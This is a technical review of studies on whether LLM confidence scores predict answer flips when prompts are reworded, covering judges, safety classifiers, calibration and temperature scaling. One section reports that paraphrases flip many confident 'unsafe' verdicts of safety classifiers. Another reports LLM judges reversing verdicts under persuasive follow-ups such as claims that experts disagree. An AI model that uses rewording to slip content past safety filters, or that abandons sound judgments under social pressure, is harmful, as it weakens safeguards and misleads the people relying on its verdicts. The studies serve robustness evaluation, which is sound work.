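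Running the same setup again changed the outcome, a win for either answer or a tie, on 21.2% of prompts, even with random sampling switched off. The chance of a change depended heavily on the margin, which Yorke took from a separate run:

| Margin | Outcomes changed by an identical rerun | Extra changes when the instructions differed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 points |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 points |
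| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 points |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 points |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 points |

The last column shows the average effect of seven alternative sets of instructions, minus the changes expected from reruns alone. New instructions affected strong preferences less, but the effect did not fall steadily as the margin grew. It was largest at a margin of 1 and still about ten points at a margin of 2.

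The instructions differed in more than wording, since some told the judge to put accuracy first and others asked for a verdict without any reasoning. With the accuracy-first instructions, 26.9% of outcomes changed, and reruns alone would account for about three quarters of that. Prompts whose outcomes changed had an average margin of 0.69, compared with 1.05 for the rest (*p* = 3.6 × 10⁻⁹). Given the number of prompts, that *p*-value implies an AUROC of roughly 0.67, about the same as in the clinical text.

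A study that counts flips on a commercial service without rerunning the original prompt will therefore overstate the effect of wording. It may also overstate how well confidence predicts that effect, because some of the predicted flips would have happened even with the original wording.

A model that gives the same answer on repeated runs may still change it when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected 20 genes from the same experimental data under two similar prompts. The selections differed between prompts even when each prompt gave highly stable results on repeated runs. But the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been appropriate.

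### The studies compared

| Study | What varied | Score | Link with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | wording of each question | entropy, one run | AUROC 0.823, or a correlation of about 0.38 |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | wording of the shared instruction | margin, one run | correlation 0.204, or an AUROC of about 0.67 if 13% of items flip |
| Ganesh and colleagues | order of options or examples; wording on Wiki-FACTOR | four scores, default prompt | clear in 11 of 12 tests, size not given |
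| Zhuo and colleagues | 12 templates | top answer's probability, averaged over all templates | confidence falls as sensitivity rises in three models, size not given |
| Yorke | a judge's instructions | strength of the verdict, separate run | AUROC roughly 0.67, inferred from the *p*-value |
| Yu and colleagues | accents, apostrophes and typos in French | margin, original input | most right-to-wrong flips in the lowest quarter of margins, in all six models |
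| *When Stability Fails* | two similar prompts | agreement between reruns | outputs depend on the prompt despite stable reruns |

Only the first two rows show how strongly a single-run score is linked to answer flips across checked or deliberately written paraphrases. Both results come from versions of the same 4-billion-parameter medical model. For a yes/no task, it is reasonable to expect an AUROC between about 0.65 and 0.85, but a particular model can fall well below that range, as unmodified MedGemma did on X-rays.

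### Predicting flips and counting them

Ganesh and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty would not replace measuring multiplicity, even if the two were closely linked. In their view, uncertainty concerns whether the model contains the information, while multiplicity concerns the answers people get when they use different prompts. Users may get conflicting answers because the model is guessing or because it contains a fact but often fails to produce it, and the harm is the same in both cases.

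A ranking by confidence doesn't show how many answers will change, since the same AUROC is compatible with a flip rate of 2% or 40%. This is a good reason to count flips when auditing a system. The count matters less when a hospital only has to choose which answers to check first, because a ranking is enough for that.

In another experiment, they added a search step that looked up a Wikipedia passage for each prompt before the model answered. On Wiki-FACTOR, paraphrasing changed the retrieved passage for 69% to 75% of the prompt-sensitive questions, depending on the model, but for only 24% to 29% of those the model consistently got right. In one case, the model usually gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired, and gave the correct year, 1989, only when the search found the right passage. Self-consistency on that question fell from 0.82 without the search to 0.45 with it. Confidence computed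 from one run reflects only the passage found in that run, so it can be high even when another wording would retrieve different evidence and lead to a different answer.

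## Answers that are confident and still flip

A confidence threshold removes only low-confidence answers, so it misses those that are confident under the base prompt but change under a paraphrase. Such answers were rare in the French test by Yu and colleagues and, at least under a strict threshold, in the chest X-ray study by Sadanandan and Behzadan. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos found many more in safety classifiers, where the flip rate of confident verdicts depended heavily on whether the verdict was "safe" or "unsafe".

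### Flip rates by confidence band

Developers use safety classifiers, which give the probability that a chatbot's response is safe, to block harmful responses. Pinneri and Louizos tested six open classifiers, two each from Meta (LLaMA Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Google (ShieldGemma). The responses came from ToxiGen, a collection built for detecting hate speech. A language model paraphrased each response, and the classifiers scored both the originals and the paraphrases. The paraphrasing changed the text under review but not the classifier's instructions.

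A score below 0.5 means "unsafe". A response is "confidently unsafe" if the original scores 0.25 or less, "confidently safe" if it scores 0.75 or more, and ambiguous in between. It counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets the opposite verdict. These are the rates before any retraining for consistency:

| Classifier | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
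| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50% (9 of 18) | 83% (10 of 12) | 0.25% (5 of 2,000) |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75% (21 of 28) | 77% (20 of 26) | 0.80% (16 of 2,000) |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (65 of 276) | 0.06% (1 of 1,700) |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% (5 of 14) | 49% (120 of 247) | 0.77% (13 of 1,700) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% (7 of 18) | 50% (24 of 48) | 0.58% (13 of 2,300) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% (17 of 32) | 51% (19 of 37) | 0.49% (11 of 2,200) |

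Pinneri and Louizos publish only the percentages, so the counts are estimates. They are the whole numbers that best fit these percentages and the other flip rates in the study's appendix. If the counts are right, each "confidently unsafe" band holds only 14 to 32 responses, so its flip rate is imprecise. A flip rate of 9 out of 15, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 80%. Even so, all six classifiers reversed more than a third of their confident "unsafe" verdicts and less than 1% of their confident "safe" ones.

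Granite Guardian 8B seems to contradict the boundary argument, because its confidently unsafe responses flipped more often than its ambiguous ones. The gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. But the ambiguous band mixes two kinds of verdict, and separating them removes the contradiction:

| Granite Guardian 8B | Confident | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" verdicts | 9 of 15 (60%) | 38 of 44 (86%) |
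| "Safe" verdicts | 1 of 1,700 (0.06%) | 27 of 232 (12%) |

Most of the ambiguous responses score just above 0.5 and rarely flip, which lowers the band's average flip rate. This explanation doesn't depend on the estimated counts. According to the published rates, 80% of all the model's "unsafe" verdicts flipped but only 60% of the confident ones did, so more than 80% of the less confident ones must have flipped. In all six classifiers, less confident verdicts flipped more often than confident verdicts of the same kind.

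Confidence does rank verdicts by stability within each kind, "safe" or "unsafe", but a single threshold for both kinds works badly. By the estimated counts, a developer who reviewed only the ambiguous responses would miss 99 of the 172 unstable responses from the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models, and 28 of the 213 from the Granite models. "Unsafe" verdicts are rare, so the developer could review all of them as well. That would leave 59 of the 385 unstable responses across the six classifiers unreviewed.

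The 0.75 cutoff is also a low bar for calling a verdict confident, because it is only 1.1 logits from the boundary. If paraphrases shift the logits with a standard deviation of 2, as they seem to in MedGemma, one paraphrase would flip an answer at that distance 29% of the time, and at least one of five independent paraphrases would do so 82% of the time.

A much stricter cutoff doesn't seem to solve the problem. Pinneri and Louizos also sorted the responses into bands after temperature scaling. They report a fitted temperature of 5 for both LLaMA Guard models. If they used that value here, a response needed an original score below about 0.004 to remain confidently unsafe. Among the responses that remained confidently unsafe, 29% still flipped for the 8B model (probably 2 of 7) and 56% for the 1B model (probably 9 of 16).

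### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

Some of these flips may be correct responses to a change of meaning. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small and fairly old model, both wrote the paraphrases and filtered them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the filter then accepted just 6.5% of the pairs rated 4 or higher. Pinneri and Louizos describe such extra filtering as optional.

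The filter probably did better than 64% on the safety data. Only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were good, and a batch of deliberate paraphrases should contain a much higher share. If 80% of the paraphrases were good and the judge made errors at the same rates, 96% of those it accepted would be good. But a slightly wrong paraphrase is harder to reject than an unrelated sentence, so the true figure may well be lower than 96%.

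Loose filtering would also raise the flip rate, since a single bad paraphrase is enough to count a response as flipped. The increase would be mainly among "unsafe" verdicts, where the high rates are, because a careless rewrite can easily soften a hateful statement but will seldom make a harmless one hateful. The 36% to 75% range is therefore best read as an upper estimate of instability under true paraphrase.

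A second test avoids the filter. Pinneri and Louizos took a standard refusal and 19 other ways of declining a request, all written and checked by people. LLaMA Guard 8B, which scores a response together with the user's request, gave the original refusal an average score of 0.999. For 14 of the 19 alternatives, the score fell by more than 0.5 with at least one request, reversing a nearly certain verdict on a sentence that plainly refuses. These drops were rare, since the average scores stayed above 0.95.

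The low flip rate of confident "safe" verdicts also depends on the style of the paraphrase. When the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, pirates, legal documents or melodrama, between 6% and 49% of confidently safe responses flipped, depending on the classifier. With these paraphrases, Granite Guardian 8B returned to the expected pattern, with ambiguous responses flipping more often (69%) than confidently unsafe ones (20%).

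### When the spread differs between items

The basic flip formula uses the same spread *s* for every item. If *s* varies by item, the formula still gives each item's flip probability, but confidence no longer determines how the items rank by that probability. An answer with a logit margin *m* of 3 has a confidence of 0.95 whatever its *s*, but if *s* is 3 instead of 1, its flip probability rises from 0.001 to Φ(−1), or 0.16. A less confident answer can be less likely to flip than that. With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.25, the confidence is only 0.62, but the flip probability is 0.02.

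Confidence can even be useless for predicting flips. Suppose 500 answers have *m* = 3 and *s* = 3, and another 500 have *m* = 1 and *s* = 1. Because *m*/*s* is 1 in both groups, paraphrasing each question once flips about 79 answers in each group. Confidence is 0.95 in the first group and 0.73 in the second, but it predicts the flips with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

If paraphrases also move the margin towards the boundary by *d* on average, the flip probability becomes

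Φ((*d* − |*m*|) / *s*).

Suppose paraphrasing makes responses look one logit safer on average, and *s* is 1. An "unsafe" verdict and a "safe" verdict that are each two logits from the boundary both have a confidence of 0.88, but the "unsafe" verdict flips with probability 0.16 and the "safe" verdict with probability 0.001.

Such a drift could explain much of the asymmetry in the safety classifiers, even if the paraphrases are good. The classifiers rated more than 95% of the responses as safe. An unusually low score may be partly due to unlucky wording, which a paraphrase will usually remove (statisticians call this regression to the mean).

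*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one source of a large *s* inside the model. The researchers split the log-odds of the right answer into contributions from individual words and combinations of words. "Green" and "hand", for example, together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. They measured these contributions by masking different sets of words and recording how the output changed. They then compared the main contributions under prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

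In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the main contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. A contribution counts as unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. When the answer changed, about half the contributions changed sign. The main conclusions about which models are more sensitive also held in another test with paraphrased instructions.

A confident answer can therefore rest on large contributions that mostly cancel. Suppose a margin of 3 is the sum of two contributions of 1.5, and a paraphrase changes each independently with a standard deviation of 20%. The margin's standard deviation, *s*, is then about 0.4, and the answer practically never flips. If the margin is instead the difference between contributions of 13 and 10, the same 20% gives an *s* of 3.3 and a flip probability of 0.18. The confidence is 0.95 in both cases. Qin and colleagues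 did not test whether answers with unstable contributions are more likely to flip later, so cancellation remains a possible explanation for these flips.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu derive their upper limit from a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer of the model. Two wordings produce two hidden states, *h*₀ and *h*₁. If the wordings are close enough, calculus gives an approximation of how much the log-probability of an answer *y* changes:

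log *p*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

where *g* is the gradient, which describes how steeply the log-probability changes in each direction from *h*₀. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

For example, if the gradient of the answer's log-probability has length 0.05 and a paraphrase moves the hidden state a distance of 40, the log-probability could change by up to 2. The answer's probability could then fall by a factor of 7.4, from 0.95 to 0.13. With a distance of 2, it could fall only to 0.86. Confidence under the base prompt is 0.95 in both cases, and it contains no information about where a paraphrase would move the hidden state.

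The gradient of the log-probability depends partly on confidence. With two possible answers, it equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of the margin, where *p* is the model's confidence in its answer. The margin's gradient is the factor that matters for flips, and *p* does not determine it. To a first approximation, a paraphrase can flip an answer only if the length of the margin's gradient times the paraphrase's distance from the original prompt exceeds the margin.

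The linear approximation is also least accurate for confident answers that flip. If a paraphrase moves the margin from 3 to −3, the log-probability falls by 3.0, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.28 because the curve is almost flat there. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation introduces errors, and for confident answers the actual fall can be about ten times the predicted one.

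Liu and Chu tested 11 small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained for comparison mostly drew images of the same class together. The comparison is not quite fair, because they scaled the image vectors to a length of one but apparently not the language model's, so some of the growth may come from longer vectors.

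To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, they copied the hidden state from one wording into the model's run on another. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log-probability of the right answer differed between wordings by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state halfway through the model reduced the difference to 1.06, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This supports a causal role, but some reduction was almost certain because a later copy leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ.

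The bound's correlation with the PromptSensiScore doesn't show that the bound can identify unstable answers either. The correlation uses averages for whole models, with only two or three models in each family. The bound also describes the worst case. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a shift in a random direction would typically produce about 2% of the maximum change.

They found that in most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state further than replacing one to three words with synonyms did. The typos that Yu and colleagues used may therefore have been a harder test than their small size suggests, which makes the stability of the confident French answers more impressive.

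*Beyond Confidence* (2026) proposes a related measure, how large a disturbance a hidden state can absorb before the output probabilities change too much. It presents this as separate from confidence. A team would still have to run a paraphrase to find out how far it moves the state.

### Stated confidence

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges. Each model picked the better response in each of 100 pairs and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Every rating was at least 70.

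Only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when Dutta and Moharir repeated the request, and none of 200 changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. But 49% reversed when a follow-up message argued for the response that the judge had rejected. The most effective message claimed that experts disagreed with the verdict, and it reversed 74%. In a second test, the message favoured a response chosen without regard to the first verdict, and 19.4% reversed.

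The judge reversed these verdicts after persuasive follow-up messages gave it a new claim or argument, so the reversals are different from flips caused by rewording a prompt. Some of them were improvements, but in the first test, 64% of the reversals for which human preferences were available moved away from those preferences.

Dutta and Moharir conclude that confidence scores can't identify unreliable verdicts. Their results rule out a cutoff at, say, 70, since every verdict would pass, but the scores might still rank verdicts by reliability. Verdicts with a confidence of 75 might reverse more often than those at 95, and the study gives no AUROC for this. Initial disagreement between the two judges was a warning sign. In the first test, the reversal rate was 75% for the 17 pairs on which they had disagreed, compared with 43% for the other 83.

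## Whether confidence scores hold when the prompt changes

Suppose a hospital accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.80, a threshold it chose using its base prompt. If someone later edits the prompt, the threshold still works as intended only if answers that score 0.80 are right as often as before. This is a separate question from whether confidence predicts flips. An edit could lower every score from 0.90 to 0.70 without changing any answer, and the hospital would review every note. It could also make more of the answers wrong while leaving the scores at 0.90, and the hospital would not notice.

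The effect of a prompt change on confidence is hard to measure because the edit often changes the answer too, so a lower score may only reflect the different answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that most studies that vary the prompt have this problem.

### How much scores move

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, avoid the problem by comparing scores only between prompts that led to equivalent answers. They have revised the study since it first appeared in January 2026. The revised version tests ten confidence methods on ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, and five of the methods on GPT-4o, using four sets of factual questions. The questions stay the same while the wording of the instruction varies. Ten instructions ask for a short answer in slightly different words, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" or "Answer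 the question as short as possible".

For each question, they take the standard deviation (SD) of the confidence scores across the instructions. They average it over all *N* questions and subtract the result from 1:

robustness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ SD(*c*ᵢ₁, *c*ᵢ₂, …),

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the confidence in the answer to question *i* under instruction *j*. A robustness of 0.95 means that the scores for one question typically vary by about 0.05. The numbers look high partly because the scale is narrow. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so robustness cannot fall below 0.5, and in the first version of the study random numbers scored 0.73.

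These are the averages over models on Natural Questions:

| Method | What the score comes from | Robustness | ECE | AUROC for right answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | token probabilities of the answer | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Boosted probability | a variant of the same | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Platt scaling | sequence likelihood, rescaled with two fitted numbers | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
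| P(True) | the model's probability that its answer is "True" | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | a number the model writes | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Calib1 | a separate text classifier that reads question and answer | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| SAPLMA | a classifier on the internal state at the end of the answer | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | a classifier on the internal state at the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
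| Attention score | a statistic of the model's attention | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Hidden score | a statistic of the model's internal states | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

Sensitivity measures how much the score changes when the answer changes. On TriviaQA, robustness ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, and SAPLMA again had the lowest value.

This movement matters more when an answer's score is close to the threshold. Suppose the score varies normally across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, as sequence likelihood typically does. If the score averages 0.85, about one wording in six will put it below a threshold of 0.80. If it averages 0.95, only about one in a thousand will.

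Confidence on some questions varied far more than the average. Qwen2.5-14B named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs under all ten instructions, but P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. Mistral-123B gave equivalent answers under all ten to a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but its stated confidence was 1.00 under five and 0.00 under five. Such swings must be rare for stated confidence. Its robustness averaged 0.986 over the four question sets, so at most about 3% of questions could vary this much, even if the others did not vary at all. For P(True) on Natural Questions, the limit is 14%.

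### Why a steady score may not be a useful one

A method can get a high robustness rating just because its confidence scores differ little from one question to the next. The attention score has a robustness of 0.99 but an AUROC of only 0.58, so it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. SAPLMA has the best AUROC in the table but the worst robustness.

The same pattern appears across methods and models. Xia and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It was −0.33 between robustness and AUROC, which means that in about two of every three pairs of cases, the one with the better AUROC was less robust. It was only −0.10 between robustness and ECE. Well-calibrated scores were therefore slightly steadier, but ECE barely predicts how far a method's scores will move when the prompt changes.

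Platt scaling shows another weakness of the robustness measure. Like temperature scaling, it keeps the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at 0.72, but robustness rises from 0.95 to 0.99 because the rescaling squeezes the scores together. This increase doesn't help an operator. In the Ti example, sequence likelihood ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 and reached 0.90 under seven of the ten instructions. Platt scaling narrowed the range to between 0.68 and 0.73 and turned 0.90 into 0.71, so a threshold of 0.71 would have accepted the answer under the same seven instructions.

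A better test for an operator would count how often rewording the prompt moves the confidence score across the threshold without changing the answer. Rescaling the scores and the threshold together cannot improve that count.

### The answers left out

Robustness covers only answers that kept their meaning, so it leaves out flips. After Xia and colleagues dropped the changed answers, 88% of instructions remained on TriviaQA, 86% on SciQ (school science questions), 70% on Natural Questions and 64% on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. Robustness on Natural Questions can therefore be 0.99 even when three answers in ten change. GPT-4o judged which answers were equivalent, and some of the changes may be its mistakes. In a check of its groupings, two people and GPT-5.5 all approved 88%.

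Excluding answers that changed with the prompt is reasonable in a study of whether the confidence score itself changes. But a hospital with only one run, under the edited prompt, can't tell which answers changed, and its threshold applies to all of them.

The sensitivity column shows how much the confidence score changes when the answer changes. For each question, Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to one prompt and grouped them by meaning. They then measured how much more the confidence differed between the most common and the rarest answer than among answers with the same meaning. Random numbers scored about 0.09 in the first version of the study, and seven of the ten methods in the table score lower.

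If rewording a prompt changes the answer, a method with low sensitivity will probably give the new answer about the same confidence as the old one, so the threshold would accept both. This is a slight extrapolation, because the experiment compared different answers to the same prompt, not answers to different prompts. P(True) did better. Its scores differed by an average of 0.35 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and by 0.23 when both were right or both were wrong, so they depended partly on correctness.

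### A calibrated score that ignores the answer

Calibration doesn't reveal this insensitivity. Xia and colleagues demonstrate the point with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question gets a random difficulty *d* between 0 and 1, and each answer is right with probability 1 − *d*. They compared four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence in each answer | ECE | AUROC | Sensitivity |
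|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − *d*, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 for every answer to every question | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 with probability 1 − *d*, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The estimator in the second row does not use the answer, yet it is almost perfectly calibrated. It also has a good AUROC, because right answers come more often from easy questions. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

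P(IK) is a real method of this kind that predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. On PopQA, P(IK) had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC above 0.8, much like the simulated estimator. If a model called a patient's multiple sclerosis "relapsing–remitting" under one prompt and "not documented" under another, a score based only on the difficulty of the note would be the same for both answers, although at most one is right.

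### Rewording the confidence question

The first version of the study covered five methods and nine models, and its abstract emphasised that methods with good calibration or discrimination could be fragile under new prompts or fail to respond to new answers. The revised abstract instead reports that most methods are robust to prompt changes but insensitive to changes in the answer.

The results changed less between the two versions than the summaries did. P(True) had an average robustness of 0.94 in the first version, and in the revised one it has 0.93 on Natural Questions and 0.95 on TriviaQA. The robustness of stated confidence changed most, rising from 0.90 to 0.99, mainly because the test changed. Xia and colleagues originally reworded the question that asks the model for its confidence, but in the revised main test they reword only the instruction for answering. They also added five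 methods, most of which are very steady.

Both tests matter to an operator, who may edit either part of a prompt. When Xia and colleagues repeated the original test in the revised study, rewording the confidence question lowered robustness from 0.986 to 0.913, which means the typical variation in a score was six times as large. Some of the seven versions of the question changed the scale or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and these gave fairly consistent scores. Others asked the model to choose from a list of phrases between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain", and these gave less consistent scores, especially in smaller models. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o had a robustness of 0.945 on this test, while OLMo-7B, a small open model, had 0.751, barely better than random numbers.

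Milder edits to the confidence question seem to do little harm in stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two different wordings, on 100 queries. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. These correlations suggest that the ranking is fairly stable, but they don't show that a fixed threshold would hold, because they would be the same if the second wording had lowered every score by 0.2. *I-CALM* (2026) measured calibration error (ECE), which is closer to what an operator needs. It tested GPT-4o mini on PopQA with four paraphrased prompts and found only slight differences in the ECE of stated confidence.

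Larger changes in prompt style are riskier. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested five prompt styles on questions about cause and effect, and none gave the best calibration throughout. Asking one small Gemma model to reason step by step lowered the ECE of its stated confidence on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC. Such a change can alter how many answers pass a confidence threshold without making the score better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

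### Whether a correction fitted on one text works on another

Many teams correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, and the fitted temperature is one more setting that stays in place when the wording changes. Yu and colleagues tested whether it still works on their edited French texts. They fitted one temperature for each model on 840 clean texts and applied it to edited versions of 3,360 others. For comparison, they also fitted temperatures on edited text. The table gives the results for the heavier edits:

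| Model | Temperature from clean text | Temperature from edited text | ECE on edited text, uncorrected | ECE on edited text with the clean-text temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.060 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.03 | 2.10 | 0.242 | 0.056 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.89 | 1.81 | 0.168 | 0.061 |
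| Gemma-3 27B | 2.38 | 2.37 | 0.166 | 0.031 |

The two temperatures never differ by more than about 4%, and the one fitted on clean text lowers ECE for every model. However, this single temperature is applied to seven kinds of task, and it makes the probabilities worse on some of them. Fitting a separate temperature for each task, still on clean text, fixes most of these cases.

The correction transferred well partly because the heavier edits hardly changed the gap between each model's accuracy and its average confidence. They lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points and average confidence by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The instruction also stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the correction would still work if a team rewrote the instruction.

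*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) had eight models judge other models' answers and asked for their confidence using three equivalent wordings of the request. Temperature scaling improved the confidence scores by similar amounts under all three wordings. The method will therefore probably work after a rewording, but a team may still have to fit a new temperature.

### Stable averages and unstable bands

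In the French results, Yu and colleagues also counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.80, before any temperature correction. For Qwen3-14B, these made up 8.1% of all answers on the clean text and 7.9% after the heavier edits; for Gemma-3 27B, they made up 16.6% and 16.9%. The share changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any of the six models. With a threshold of 0.80, an operator would have accepted nearly the same number of errors on the edited text as on the clean text, though that number was already high for the Gemma models.

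Individual answers were less stable, since the heavier edits changed 4% to 12% of them. But the quarter of originally right answers with the smallest margins accounted for 63% of the changes from right to wrong in Gemma-3 4B and 83% to 94% in the other five models. Few confident right answers became wrong, which helps explain why errors above the threshold hardly increased.

At lower confidence levels, the same score can correspond to a different accuracy once the prompt changes. On clean text, Qwen3-14B was right on 50.9% of the answers it gave with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5. After the heavier edits, it was right on only 33.6% of answers in that band, although their average confidence was still about 46%. Its overall ECE fell slightly, from 0.065 to 0.060, so an operator who monitored only ECE would have missed this drop in accuracy.

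ECE barely reflects the change because the band is small. The percentages are consistent with 56 right answers out of 110 before the edits and 45 out of 134 after them, so the band would hold at most 4% of the test. Its larger error would then add only about 0.003 to the ECE. Chance may also explain part of the change. If those counts are right, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one band in a hundred, but six models have several dozen bands between them, and Yu and colleagues chose this one as an illustration. The band also contains partly different questions before and after the edits, because the edits moved some answers into it and others out.

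The example matters most to a team that sets a low confidence threshold, such as 0.45, to answer as many questions as possible. For confidence scores between 0.8 and 1.0, the relationship between confidence and accuracy stayed close to the original in all six models.

### When the score disappears or changes scale

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five prompt templates on small models. The templates paraphrased the task, moved the instruction, added three worked examples, changed the output format, or left out the explicit instruction. After each answer, they used the same follow-up question to ask the model for its confidence as a decimal.

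In some cases the model rarely gave a readable score. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, Mistral-7B replied with a readable number 0.2% of the time after one template and 94% to 99% of the time after three others. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, the share ranged from 0.6% to 99%. When the follow-up question asked for a percentage instead, the worst SST-2 figure rose from 0.2% to 32%. After a switch to one of the worst templates, software that treats a missing score as low confidence would send nearly every answer for review, while software that skips the check when the score is missing would accept nearly every answer. The problem is milder in the judge models of *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, where 1.8% to 10.7% of requests for a confidence score failed, depending on the wording.

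When the models stated a confidence, changing from decimals to percentages usually made little difference. On MMLU-Pro, three of the five main models stayed within three percentage points of their original overconfidence. Phi-4-mini's stated confidence went from 61 to 70 points above its accuracy. Llama-3.2 3B's went from 60 to 32 points above, but the 32 comes from a single template because too few of its replies to the other templates contained a readable percentage.

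Token probabilities never go missing in this way, but a template can change their scale. If a prompt makes the model more likely to begin with another word, the probability of every answer label falls, even if one label is still much more likely than the rest. For Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the changed output format, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probabilities and 0.066 after rescaling them over the valid labels. Rescaling can only raise a label's probability, so the raw scores must have been far too low. With an ECE of 0.891, the model must have been right at least 89% of the time, while its raw confidence averaged at most about 0.11. A threshold of 0.80 on the raw probability would have rejected most of those right answers.

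Choosing between raw and rescaled probabilities changed ECE most when the prompt included worked examples (by 0.247 on average) and least when the instruction was moved (by 0.085). Part of this effect comes from a flaw that Karmakar and Chatterjee found in their own program, which used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to mark it. With a single rule, the average change over all templates falls from 0.149 to 0.114, and the median is 0.017, so most combinations of model, test and template barely change but a few change a lot. A team that uses token probabilities can avoid the problem by rescaling them before applying a threshold.

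Rescaling doesn't help if the edit makes the model less accurate. Moving the instruction away from the news story lowered Llama-3.2 3B's accuracy on AG News from 75% to 28%. A score that was calibrated before the move would have to fall by 47 points on average to stay calibrated, and if it didn't fall at all, ECE would be at least 0.47. The audit averages its ECE figures over templates, so we can't tell from them how far the model's confidence fell. A team can check its own system by labelling a sample of answers under the new prompt and comparing their accuracy with their average confidence.

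## Whether stability needs an objective of its own

A team with an unstable prompt can keep tuning what it already measures if better accuracy or calibration also makes the prompt more stable. Otherwise, it has to measure separately how often rewording changes the answer, and may have to give up some accuracy to reduce those changes. Kolbeinsson and colleagues argue for a separate stability objective, while Pinneri and Louizos argue in *Guarding the Meaning* that calibration and consistency improve together.

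Improving calibration does not necessarily make a model's answers more stable, because temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration without changing any answer. Whether training for stability improves calibration depends on the model. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in four of Pinneri and Louizos's six safety classifiers and rose in the other two.

### Adding stability to the objective

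Kolbeinsson and colleagues score each prompt *P* with

*J*(*P*) = *w*₁ × accuracy(*P*) + *w*₂ × stability(*P*),

where stability is the flip rate with its sign reversed. A program runs the current prompt and several paraphrases of it on a set of labelled items. It then shows a language model the prompt, its scores, and examples of items that it got wrong or that flipped, and asks for new candidate prompts. The candidate with the highest *J* replaces the current prompt if it scores better. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds bring no improvement.

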